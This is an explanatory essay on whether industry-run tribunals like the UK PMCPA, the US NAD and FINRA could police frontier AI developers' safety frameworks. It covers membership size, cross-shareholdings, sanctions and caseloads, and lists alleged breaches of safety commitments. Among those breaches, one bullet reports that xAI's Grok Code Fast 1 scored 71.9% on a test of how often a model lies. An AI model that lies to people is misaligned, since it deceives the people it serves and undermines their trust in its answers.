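# Why industry tribunals may not fit frontier AI, with few developers and rare technical disputes

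## What industry tribunals do and what frontier AI would ask of them

An industry tribunal is a body that an industry sets up and pays for to decide whether a member has broken the industry's code, and to impose a sanction if it has. American advertisers have one, as do companies that sell prescription medicines in the United Kingdom. These tribunals take complaints from competitors and the public, consider arguments from both sides, mostly in writing, and publish their reasons. They are not courts, and a ruling against a company does not mean it broke the law.

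In 2026 Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, argued for an industry-run AI regulator under government supervision, and by September news reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a self-regulator of their own. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading ones already publish safety frameworks, in which they say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A tribunal for these companies would mainly have to decide whether a company had done what its framework promised.

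Whether a tribunal could answer it depends on what tribunals need in order to work, and an ordinary case shows most of that.

### One complaint, from start to finish

The UK medicines tribunal, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), administers the code of the drug companies' trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The ABPI's board appoints the PMCPA, but the PMCPA's chief executive does not report to the ABPI's president on decisions about complaints, under the opening chapter of the PMCPA's constitution, *1 Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority*.

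On 31 October 2024 the drug company Sanofi hosted an awards evening for diabetes care at its UK head office. Two weeks later an anonymous attendee complained that most of the prizes had gone to work on type 1 diabetes and that Sanofi was preparing to launch teplizumab, a type 1 drug not yet licensed in the UK. *Complainant v Sanofi* (2026), the PMCPA's case report, reproduces the exchange that followed. The PMCPA picked out two clauses of the code, one requiring high standards at all times (Clause 5.1) and one forbidding disguised promotion (Clause 15.6), and asked Sanofi to respond.

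In a long reply, Sanofi said that only three of the 31 judges were its employees, and that each sat on a separate panel of about ten. It added that the award categories had hardly changed in years. The media company that organised the awards had counted the entries on Sanofi's behalf and found that 52% concerned type 1 diabetes and 21% type 2, which would explain the run of type 1 winners.

The PMCPA relies on evidence from the two parties rather than investigating complaints itself, though it can ask third parties for more where necessary. The complainant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. A Panel of the PMCPA's own staff and co-opted members then decides, with a quorum of two. The PMCPA's *2 Code of Practice Panel* bars the person who prepared the case from sitting.

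The Panel accepted that Sanofi's judges could not have steered the prizes. It also cleared the company of disguised promotion. Twenty-three Sanofi staff had attended an evening with two hours set aside for networking, but the Panel had no evidence of what they discussed there. What it did find was that guests might not have realised how deeply Sanofi was involved in the awards, which Sanofi funded in full and helped to shape and judge. That, the Panel ruled, fell short of high standards. (In passing, the Panel repeated the organiser's figures and put the remaining entries at 30%, when the numbers leave 20%. Nothing turned on the slip, but it gives some idea of how hard such a body presses on the figures it receives.)

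Sanofi appealed. The Appeal Board has nine independent members, including a legally qualified chair, and eight from industry, and the PMCPA's *Appeal procedures* guarantee the independent members a majority at every meeting. Each side normally gets 15 minutes and may not bring new material to the hearing. Sanofi argued that the Panel had ruled on transparency, which the complainant had never raised. It also pointed to its logo on the front of the awards booklet and its name on the building. The Appeal Board held that transparency was inseparable from the original suspicion, noted that Sanofi staff made up a quarter of the committee that set the categories, and upheld the Panel's finding of a breach. The case closed on 7 January 2026, nearly fourteen months after the complaint.

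*8 Code of Practice Panel*, the PMCPA's chapter on rulings, gives a company that loses a case five working days to sign an undertaking that it will stop the activity and take all possible steps to avoid a repeat. The company also pays an administrative charge for each breach, and the Authority publishes a case report naming it. For a firm of Sanofi's size, the charge is small and the report is an embarrassment.

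The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts, since everyone could read the booklet and the guest list. They argued over the impression these gave. An even more routine case, the PMCPA's *Health Professional v AstraZeneca*, concerned an email newsletter whose subject line mentioned Raynaud's phenomenon and whose contents included drug advertisements. AstraZeneca admitted disguised promotion under one clause, denied breaching two others, and argued that an earlier ruling the complainant cited was about a different kind of email. The Panel found breaches of two clauses and cleared the company on the third. The same complaint produced seven parallel cases against other companies. A tribunal that regularly hears cases like these builds up precedents, and member companies learn from them what they can and can't do.

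### When a member walks out

The PMCPA has heavier penalties. The PMCPA's *12 Code of Practice Appeal Board* lists audits, a period in which the company must submit promotional material for checking before use, corrective statements and a published reprimand. As the most severe penalty, the trade association can suspend or expel a member under the PMCPA's *14 Code of Practice Appeal Board*. All of these penalties depend on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw.

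In January 2026 Theramex, a company that makes hormone treatments, announced that it no longer accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction. The Panel had ruled 13 breaches against it, many of them serious, because the company had failed for several years to keep its prescribing information up to date. When Theramex withdrew, the Appeal Board was waiting to hear what it had done to put things right. The PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026) includes an order for an audit, which Theramex must undergo only if it asks to come back. Publicity was the only tool left that did not need the company's cooperation, and the PMCPA (2026) said in a press release that an advertisement would appear in the *BMJ* and the *Nursing Standard*.

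Responsibility for overseeing Theramex passed to the government's medicines regulator. In an August 2026 consultation document, the PMCPA (2026) conceded that companies could leave without making any commitment about complaints still in progress, that this might delay regulatory action, and that the PMCPA had sometimes been unable to recover its costs. It proposed to hold departing companies liable for every complaint received while they were members.

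The US advertising tribunal has a similar backstop. Taking part is voluntary, but BBB National Programs, which runs the tribunal, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that if an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the tribunal refers it to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission. So even the voluntary tribunals rely on a state regulator. Anyone who wants a voluntary tribunal for AI has to say who would deal with a developer that refuses to cooperate.

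A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) prevents firms from escaping its rules by quitting. It is a private industry body whose rules bind members by law and whose decisions a government agency can review. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, so a firm cannot resign and go on trading. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business.

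On appeal, a FINRA committee can increase a penalty as well as reduce it, according to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council* page, so appealing carries some risk. The firm can then go to the SEC. A US court explained, in an opinion on vLex about FINRA's predecessor, that the SEC can also take up a case on its own initiative and decide it afresh. The court called bodies like that predecessor "quasi-governmental agencies".

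Legal force does not make an SRO act faster. FINRA does not actively enforce a sanction while an appeal is pending, whereas the voluntary PMCPA may require a company to suspend an activity during an appeal if it considers the breach serious or a likely danger to patients. For AI, the power to suspend could matter more than the size of any fine, because a model that should never have been released might stay in use throughout a case like Sanofi's, which lasted fourteen months.

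### What the AI case would look like

Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body for safety research and best practices, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms, on standard benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In a safety framework, a developer ties its promises to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon until certain protections are in place.

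Thomas gives the example of a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The industry body's rules then require further safety tests before release. If the developer releases the model without completing them, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer. A tribunal could handle that case fairly easily, because records would show whether the developer had completed the tests.

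The case would be much harder if one fact changed. Suppose the company ran every test, reported a score just below the threshold and released the model, and a former employee then complained that the testers did not try hard enough. The complaint is about elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. The panel would have to decide how dangerous the model would have looked under better testing, which it could not do by reading a booklet. It would probably have to rerun the tests or hire someone who could, and a body like the PMCPA, which takes its evidence from the parties, does not usually do either.

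Sanofi and AstraZeneca answered to a shared code that neither could rewrite alone, but each AI developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. Thomas's article opens with Anthropic abandoning a safety guarantee for new model releases on the ground that competitors were "blazing ahead". If a company drops a promise before acting against it, there is no breach for a tribunal to rule on. Unless the developers first agreed on a common code, the tribunal would be holding each developer to the standard that developer had chosen, and the one with the most cautious framework would run the greatest risk of a breach.

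### The argument and its opponents

The case against an industry tribunal for frontier AI runs like this:

1. Tribunals work when they have many members, so that no single company can dominate the bench or the budget.
2. They work when cases are frequent and the stakes low, so that precedents build up and a losing company can afford to comply.
3. They work when the industry has a shared reputation, meaning that outsiders judge every firm by the conduct of any one of them. Each firm then has a reason to pay for policing the others.
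4. Frontier AI has few developers, rare disputes with a great deal riding on them, and companies that may well gain when a rival is disgraced.
5. Its disputes would turn on contested measurements of what a model can do.
6. Some of the evidence would be too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to air.
7. So a tribunal of the familiar kind would not fit.

The first three premises generalise from existing tribunals, but the argument works only if they describe things tribunals cannot do without. If a large membership is merely typical of tribunals, its absence from AI proves little. The third premise has some support in the medicines code, which makes it an offence to bring discredit upon the industry. This clause implies that one company's failings are a problem for all the others. Theramex was guilty of breaching it as well.

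Premises 5 and 6 differ from the rest because they would cause trouble even for a tribunal with a thousand members. Existing tribunals already face milder forms of both difficulties. The US advertising tribunal's rules, BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), allow it to turn away a complaint too technical for it to analyse meaningfully. They also let an advertiser keep trade secrets from the challenger if it supplies a full summary. The PMCPA is stricter about openness and, as a general principle, requires a company to let the complainant see whatever it wants the Appeal Board to consider. The PMCPA has also ruled on how companies presented vaccine trial results, and its two levels did not always agree. Fierce Pharma's *GSK overturns UK watchdog's most serious sanction in COVID press release row* reports one reversal. But those cases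 concerned the use of relative efficacy figures in press releases, which a panel can judge without running a trial.

Opponents of the argument say that small numbers help. A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than a few thousand, and each can see whether the others are keeping it. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members and admits that this concentrates power, but adds that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers in a way that no frontier developer could. Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar, goes further, arguing in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that private standards work best in oligopolies, industries with only a few sellers. His examples are goods like fish and lumber, where big corporate customers refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore the standard. This is decent evidence that a concentrated industry can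 adopt and enforce rules. It is weaker evidence that the same few companies could judge one of their own when the facts are in dispute, and Maurer's mechanism needs customers powerful enough to insist on the standard.

The other reply is that an AI tribunal need not copy the PMCPA. Tribunals often change their procedures. The advertising tribunal has a fast track for single, well-defined issues and a complex track for cases with several expert reports, and the PMCPA now wants to stop companies from leaving the way Theramex did. An AI tribunal could have a bench with no industry members, its own testing staff, partly closed hearings and a law to keep members in. Each of these changes answers one of the premises but also reduces the industry's control. Together, they would make the tribunal look much more like a public regulator funded by the industry.

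## How many member companies a tribunal needs

Industry tribunals usually have the support of many companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an income of well over a billion dollars a year. Well over a hundred drug companies accept the PMCPA's rulings. Some belong to the trade association and pay a yearly levy towards the tribunal, while non-members have agreed to follow the code. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints about advertisements, has no member companies. Advertisers pay a levy of 0.1% on the space they buy, and a separate body collects it so that the people deciding a case do not know who has paid what.

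The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the board, and the forum's income was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The forum's membership is a fair guide to who would belong to a tribunal. With so few members, it would matter a great deal who paid for the tribunal, who could hear a case, and whether the tribunal could expel a member and still function.

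### When one of three payers leaves

Suppose a tribunal costs $30 million a year and three companies each pay $10 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the obvious three, since they hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If one leaves, the tribunal loses a third of its income. To keep it running, the other two would each have to pay $15 million, 50% more than before, for a tribunal that no longer covers their rival.

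| Equal payers | Income lost when one leaves | Rise in each remaining bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A tribunal's costs would be tiny for these companies. A tribunal with a hundred times the Frontier Model Forum's income would cost three members $100 million each, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. If one member left, the other two could easily cover the gap, but they might not want to, because they would still have to follow rules that their competitor had just escaped. A company can therefore threaten to leave as a way to bargain over how the tribunal treats it, even if nobody is worried about the money.

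### Who is left to hear a case

Suppose that OpenAI accuses Anthropic of skipping tests it had promised in its safety framework, and that the Frontier Model Forum's six members supply the panel. Neither party can judge its own case, and any ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would also exclude a company that owns part of either one.

Amazon is excluded on both counts because it has stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. It held 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion, when the shares began trading, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). It also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced. The resulting stake is roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

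Google is excluded because it held 13.4% of Anthropic. Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the time of the listing, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that Microsoft also earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

That leaves Meta, which is not among the investors named in Anthropic's private sale or in OpenAI's February announcement. But Meta competes with both parties, and it would be the only panel member, while even the PMCPA's panel needs two people to decide a case.

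The companies could try to loosen the rule by exempting non-voting shares, since Amazon and Google hold only such shares in Anthropic and can't use them to direct it. But under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares have the same rights as ordinary ones except for voting and conversion. A ruling that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would still cost Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper. Owning part of both parties wouldn't make Amazon neutral either, because its Anthropic stake is worth about three times what it put into OpenAI. Exempting holdings below 10% would probably change nothing, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own more than 10% of at least one party.

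The number of member companies that could hear a case also depends on which company is accused. If a member of the public complained about Anthropic, only Meta and OpenAI could sit. If the complaint were about Meta, all five of its competitors on the tribunal could sit, because none of these stakes is in Meta. If the tribunal's only members were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody could hear a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google owns part of Anthropic.

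With a hundred members this problem hardly comes up. Strike out five of them and 95 remain.

### What a member has to fear

A company that breaks a rule usually gains something by it, if only time. Call the gain B. Let p be the chance that the tribunal rules against the company, and S what an adverse ruling would cost it. A company that thinks only about money will comply when

pS ≥ B

If releasing a model before finishing the promised tests is worth $100 million to a developer, and the tribunal would catch the breach half the time, then a ruling has to cost the developer at least $200 million to deter the breach. Administrative charges like the PMCPA's are far smaller. Most of the $200 million would have to come from bad publicity and the threat of expulsion, and that threat deters a company only to the extent that it expects the tribunal to carry it out.

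In an invented example, a ruling would cost an ordinary member of a large body $1 million in charges and $20 million in lost goodwill. Membership is worth $200 million to the company because customers insist on it, and there is a 90% chance that the tribunal would expel it. S is therefore 1 + 20 + (0.9 × 200), or $201 million, so the company only just has reason to comply.

If the company were instead a market leader, it could join or found a rival body and keep most of the benefits of membership, so expulsion would cost it only $50 million. The tribunal would also hesitate to expel it, because that would leave a large part of the industry outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. If the chance of expulsion is 20%, S falls to 1 + 20 + 10, or $31 million. The company would then make a net gain of $69 million by breaking the rule, even if the tribunal caught every breach.

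A member that can resign can also compare the penalty with the consequences of leaving and choose whichever is less damaging, as Theramex in effect did.

A rival body may be a realistic threat, since founding one seems easy. The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023. In July 2026 technology companies formed another group to promote AI safety and security (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026), and news of the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed two months later. None of these is a tribunal, and a body founded by a company that had just lost a case would impress few people. But the company could still say that it belonged to a safety organisation, and busy customers might not ask which one.

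After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public distrust spread to chemical companies in general, and in 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, judged that the programme would probably have collapsed if leading firms such as Dow and DuPont had left, but that it hardly mattered whether small firms took part. A tribunal that depends on its large members in this way can discipline the small ones but has little hold over the large ones, and frontier AI developers are all large.

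### The case for small groups

However, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups find it easier than large ones to provide collective goods, which benefit everyone in the group whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a trusted tribunal is worth $600 million a year to the AI industry and costs $30 million to run. If six companies share the benefit equally, each gains $100 million, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid the full cost. If 3,000 companies share it equally, each gains only $200,000, so none would fund the tribunal alone, and each does best by letting the others pay.

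Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or some private reward for those who contribute. FINRA is an example of compulsion, since the law requires brokers to join. Its membership is huge because of that requirement, so its size is poor evidence that a tribunal needs thousands of members. A voluntary body of the same size might never have formed.

Research on the chemical industry supports part of Olson's case. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data to test two explanations of why firms stayed in a programme when others were benefiting without contributing. The evidence favoured the explanation that members wanted to preserve a generally useful institution over the explanation that they got something outsiders did not. This is encouraging for a small group, where every member can see that its own departure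 might cause the institution to collapse.

Expulsion is a weak threat against a firm that values the institution mainly for what it does for the whole industry. As long as the institution survives, the firm still gets that benefit after being expelled.

Responsible Care survived, but its members did not necessarily behave well. For the first decade they monitored themselves, and the programme had no history of expelling anyone. Lenox, summarising work with Andrew King, reports that dirtier firms tended to join, apparently for the cover membership gave them. Members did not cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. A later comparison covered four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. It found that the programmes that had expelled members had avoided attracting the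 worst performers. Lenox suspects that the expulsions explain the difference, though four programmes are too few to confirm this.

Lenox's conditions for effective self-regulation are therefore fairly demanding. The body must check what its members do and remove those that fail. It also needs some leading firms that would lose so much if it collapsed that they keep it going while others take advantage. Six frontier developers might well meet this last condition, since all of them are leading firms. But if the body cannot do without any of them, it will struggle to remove one that fails.

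In comparisons of voluntary corporate codes on the environment, labour and privacy, companies are most likely to regulate themselves when government rules are a real threat, activists are pressing them, and their reputation is valuable. It also helps if competition is fairly weak, companies have invested in assets they cannot easily use for anything else, and they are used to sharing information and reaching agreement. Industries rarely meet all these conditions.

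Frontier AI has some of them. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But competition is strong. Anthropic's share prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once.

### Agreeing on rules and judging one another

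Olson's argument is about getting companies to provide something they all want, such as a credible tribunal. The whole industry may benefit from the tribunal, but a ruling burdens only the company that loses, which then has a strong reason to resist it. A small membership could help companies set up a tribunal but make it harder to enforce rulings against one of them.

The best numbers on this come from Japan. Schaede (1998), in *Self-Regulation and the Sanctuary Strategy*, analysed 1,153 industry associations with a median membership of 78. Schaede identified the active self-regulators by combining a list of associations that the antitrust authority had investigated with the judgements of six government officials. The combined market share of an industry's three largest firms did not reliably predict self-regulation. If anything, concentrated industries were slightly less likely to be identified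 as self-regulators, perhaps because a few firms can reach an understanding without a formal agreement.

The share of members with a seat on the board did predict active self-regulation, with the odds more than doubling between associations with almost no members on the board and those with all of them. The average association had about 0.3 directors per member, and Schaede treats a ratio above 0.8 as a strong sign of close cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's ratio is 1. Industries with fast technological change also had more rule-making, which suits AI. Schaede's explanation is that government rules go out of date quickly in such industries.

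So a body like the Frontier Model Forum looks well placed to write a common code. Whether it could enforce one against a member is unclear, because Schaede measured rule-making and collusion and had no data on how associations judged their members. Associations with most of their members on the board were more likely to make rules, but also more likely to have faced an antitrust investigation. That is worrying, because companies that easily agree on standards may just as easily agree to be lenient with one another.

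In a group of six companies, one that judges a competitor this year can expect that competitor to judge it before long. It might be lenient in the hope of leniency in return, or the two might start a feud. If a tribunal filled eight industry seats at random from a hundred companies, each company would have only an 8% chance of sitting on a particular case, so it would have much less reason to do favours or bear grudges.

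Having few members raises p, since a breach is harder to hide among a few rivals. The example of INPO, the US nuclear operators' institute, suggests that close mutual scrutiny can work with far fewer members than FINRA has. But a higher p makes up for a low S only to a point, since even certain detection was not enough in the example of the market leader.

Agreeing on a code and supplying the judges therefore probably require different numbers of companies. Six companies may be plenty to agree on a code but too few to supply the judges, so their agreement on a code wouldn't prove that they could also staff a tribunal.

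### Taking the members off the bench

The obvious fix is for the companies to stop judging one another. The PMCPA goes some way towards this by giving independent members a majority on appeals. An AI tribunal could go further and appoint only people who own no shares in any developer and have not recently worked for one. This would remove the problem in the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the tribunal's members would no longer come from the member companies.

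Finding such people would take some effort, because those who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for a developer or taken its money. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors pay for, gave grants to 12 recipients in its first round and 11 in its second, some of them to develop the kind of test that a tribunal would have to assess. But a past grant is a much smaller conflict than a stake worth $161 billion, and a tribunal could deal with it by requiring disclosure and a waiting period. The shortage is therefore probably only a minor problem.

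A tribunal's funding is harder to separate from its members. One idea is that the accused should not pay for its own case. This works well with a hundred members, because the other 99 split the cost, but with only three, the accused's two closest competitors would fund the case against it. If the three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI brought a complaint against Anthropic, a rule excluding both parties would leave Google, which owns part of Anthropic, to pay for the whole case.

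The ASA's method, in which a separate body collects a small levy on sales, would hide who had paid what. In AI, the natural place to collect it is the cloud platforms through which many customers buy their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run those platforms, so three members would be collecting money on competitors' sales. With so few payers, the tribunal could still guess roughly what each had contributed.

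Paying in advance is simpler. If three companies each put five years of contributions, at $10 million a year, into a trust and could not withdraw them, the tribunal would have $150 million and could operate for five years even if companies left. The Frontier Model Forum already asks for a weaker commitment of at least three years of financial support.

Independent judges and prepaid money do not raise S, because they don't make a ruling hurt more. The companies could raise it by posting a bond, a deposit that a member forfeits if it breaks the code or resigns to avoid a ruling. In the example of the market leader, S was $31 million and needed to be $200 million, so a bond of $169 million would close the gap without any change in the law. The developers could afford that, but they might not be allowed to do it. Lenox points out that fines imposed by a trade association tend to raise antitrust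 concerns, and a forfeited bond closely resembles a fine.

The alternative is a law that requires companies to join before they can do business, as brokers must. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the planned body as modelled on the US financial self-regulator, but The Information reports that the companies mean to start without government oversight, so membership would presumably be voluntary.

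Even with compulsory membership, suspending a member would cause more disruption in a small industry than in a large one. When FINRA bars a broker, the broker's customers can move to one of thousands of others. Suspending one of three leading AI developers would disrupt far more people, including other members. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, as Lichtenberg reports, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Suspending Anthropic's models would therefore reduce the income of three other members of the tribunal.

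## Whether a tribunal needs a steady flow of cases

Existing tribunals are busy, mostly with minor cases. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the part of BBB National Programs that rules on US advertising, closed 143 cases in 2025, according to the *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). The PMCPA decided 161. FINRA disciplines its members and supplies arbitrators for disputes over money, mostly between investors and their brokers.

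| Tribunal | Latest count | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 143 cases closed in 2025, including 24 checks on whether advertisers had obeyed earlier decisions | Decision 20 business days after the final meeting, or 30 in complex cases |
| PMCPA | 262 complaints in 2025, of which 100 went forward | 52 weeks for complaints received in 2024 |
| FINRA discipline | 431 actions in 2025 | No comparable figure |
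| FINRA arbitration | 2,597 cases filed in 2025, and 2,010 in the first nine months of 2026 | 13.8 months, or 16.4 with a regular hearing |

The PMCPA's counts come from its *Annual Report 2025*, and its average comes from its chief executive, Fell (2026), in *2025 Annual Report*. Complaints from 2025 have averaged only 34 weeks so far, but 23 of the 100 were still open at the end of June 2026, and the slower cases are likely to raise the average as they close. The arbitration figures come from FINRA's *2025 Dispute Resolution Statistics* and the running totals in its *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics*. The disciplinary count comes from a law firm and was reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The same firm counted 552 actions in 2024, while FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives 730 because FINRA includes minor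 violations and cases it handles for stock exchanges.

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon produced 15 of the NAD's 2025 decisions just by complaining about one another, so large memberships don't fully explain these numbers. Three companies can keep a tribunal busy if they constantly do things that a rule covers and a rival can see, as mobile phone companies do when they advertise. An AI tribunal with few members therefore wouldn't necessarily have few cases. Its caseload would depend on how often developers do something that somebody could complain about.

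### What minor cases are good for

Minor cases let a tribunal raise its penalties gradually. Of the 119 PMCPA cases that began with a complaint in 2024, 69 ended with at least one breach. In 16, the company was found to have brought discredit on the industry, a ruling that is advertised in the professional press. The Appeal Board imposed further sanctions in two cases and reported no company to the trade association for possible expulsion. Most companies that lose get a small charge and a warning, and the tribunal learns which of them ignore warnings.

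The NAD's dealings with T-Mobile followed the same pattern. In January 2025, after a complaint from AT&T, the NAD recommended that T-Mobile change or drop claims about its wireless plans. It checked compliance in October and again in December. That December, another AT&T complaint about T-Mobile ended in a referral to the government. If an AI tribunal's first case against a developer concerned a dangerous model, the tribunal would have no such history with the developer and would have to choose between a token penalty and a drastic one.

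A steady flow of cases also lowers the cost of each one. A tribunal that costs $30 million a year spends $200,000 per case if it hears 150 cases, but $15 million per case if it hears two, mostly to keep experts available. The developers could afford that, but the budget would be easy to cut because the tribunal would have so few cases to justify it.

A steady flow of cases also gives tribunal members practice. The PMCPA's Panel has about a dozen members, plus a few people it can call in, and each case needs at least two of them. The average member must have sat on more than 20 cases in 2025. If an AI tribunal drew panels of three from a dozen people and heard two cases a year, each person would sit, on average, once every two years.

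Not every judge needs that much practice, though. The NAD's appeal body has a pool of 93 panellists for 2026, who serve two-year terms. It heard eight appeals in 2025. With five people on a panel, the average panellist would sit less than once per term, which is no better than in the AI example. This works because the NAD's permanent lawyers have already worked through each case and written a long decision. The appeal body upheld all eight decisions. An AI tribunal would also need experienced people somewhere, but its permanent staff would have only the same two cases to learn from.

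### Why private judges leave few precedents

The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) that private judges will produce too few precedents. The parties pay to have their own dispute settled, but a careful explanation of the result mainly helps strangers who will have similar disputes later and pay nothing for it. Competing judges can also copy it. A private judge who lives on fees also has a reason to keep the rules vague, since clear rules lead to fewer disputes.

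FINRA's arbitration fits this theory well. Its arbitrators generally don't explain an award unless both sides ask them to, and they decided only 20% of the cases that closed in 2025. Most of the rest settled. As a result, FINRA's thousands of cases a year produce almost no precedent. To build precedent, a tribunal must publish its reasons as well as hear many cases.

The PMCPA has less of a problem because drug companies fund it jointly and all benefit from knowing what the code means. An AI tribunal funded by all its members would have the same advantage. Its members might still prefer short rulings, because a developer that loses a case about its safety tests will not want a long account of what went wrong, and its competitors know they could lose a similar case.

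### How many AI disputes there have been

A reasonable rule is to count an incident as a past dispute if, since the start of 2023, someone has publicly accused a named frontier developer of breaking one of its own written safety commitments through a specific act or omission. Several complaints about the same incident count as one dispute. Weakening a commitment doesn't count, nor does lobbying that contradicts the developer's public statements.

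At least seven incidents qualify. Press reports and politicians supplied three of them:

- Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given its team for controlling superintelligent AI the share of computing power it had promised, 20%.
- OpenAI employees told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model, despite its promises to the White House.
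- Sixty British politicians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking an international pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without prompt safety information.

The other four appear in Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies:

- xAI published a full safety framework six months after the deadline it had accepted.
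- A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% on a test of how often a model lies. The framework barred deployment above 50%.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that critics said its framework required.
- Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that month and relied on safety evaluations of an earlier model.

Seven incidents in nearly four years is about two a year. A thorough search would surely find more, perhaps a dozen in all, or about three a year. A looser rule would produce a much longer list. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, includes inconsistent statements and shifting positions as well as broken promises. The stricter rule leaves out Gallagher's most important example, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause development.

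Some of these disputes look fairly ordinary. xAI argued that the limit on lying didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A panel could decide that by reading the framework, much as the PMCPA decides what counts as disguised promotion. Google argued that Deep Think ran on a model it had already evaluated, and its own records should settle whether that is true. So a lack of disputes that a tribunal could handle doesn't fully explain the shortage of cases.

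### How long a precedent lasts

A precedent is useful only while the rule it interprets remains in force. A rough estimate of the stock of usable precedents is therefore

usable precedents = cases per year × years the rule stays unchanged

An AI tribunal that heard two cases a year, under frameworks that developers rewrite annually, would decide at most two cases under any one version of a framework. A tribunal that hears 150 cases a year under a code that lasts five years decides 750 cases under the same code.

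| | Rules last 1 year | Rules last 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases a year | 2 | 10 |
| 150 cases a year | 150 | 750 |

Most of the difference comes from the caseload. Freezing the frameworks for five years would only raise the AI tribunal's stock to ten.

Some developers revise their frameworks more often than the assumed once a year, and others less often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted nine versions of Anthropic's framework, which dates from September 2023, and only two of OpenAI's. But a new version doesn't replace every rule. One revision of Anthropic's framework substantively changed five of its 61 commitments, so a ruling on any of the other 56 would still have applied.

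The figure of 750 is also misleading because many cases repeat one another. The complaint about the Raynaud's newsletter led to eight cases about the same email, and the later ones must have added little to the first. But a single case can also settle several points. The PMCPA's 119 cases from 2024 produced 1,000 rulings on clauses of the code, more than eight each. If AI cases were as productive, two a year would give about 17 rulings. That is a more respectable number, but the rulings might be spread over several companies' frameworks, and a ruling on the wording of xAI's would help little in interpreting Google's.

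A tribunal can also explain its rules before anyone breaks them. In 2025 the PMCPA answered 161 queries about its code, the same number as the cases it decided, and published new guidance. An AI tribunal could have told xAI in advance whether the limit on lying covered coding models. Such guidance is a decent substitute for precedent when a rule's meaning is unclear. It helps less when the dispute is about whether a company's tests were good enough, because the answer depends on details that nobody would think to ask about beforehand.

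### Three acquittals in a row

If an AI tribunal's first three rulings all favoured the accused developer, critics would say that the industry was protecting its members. They might be right, but three rulings would be weak evidence of it.

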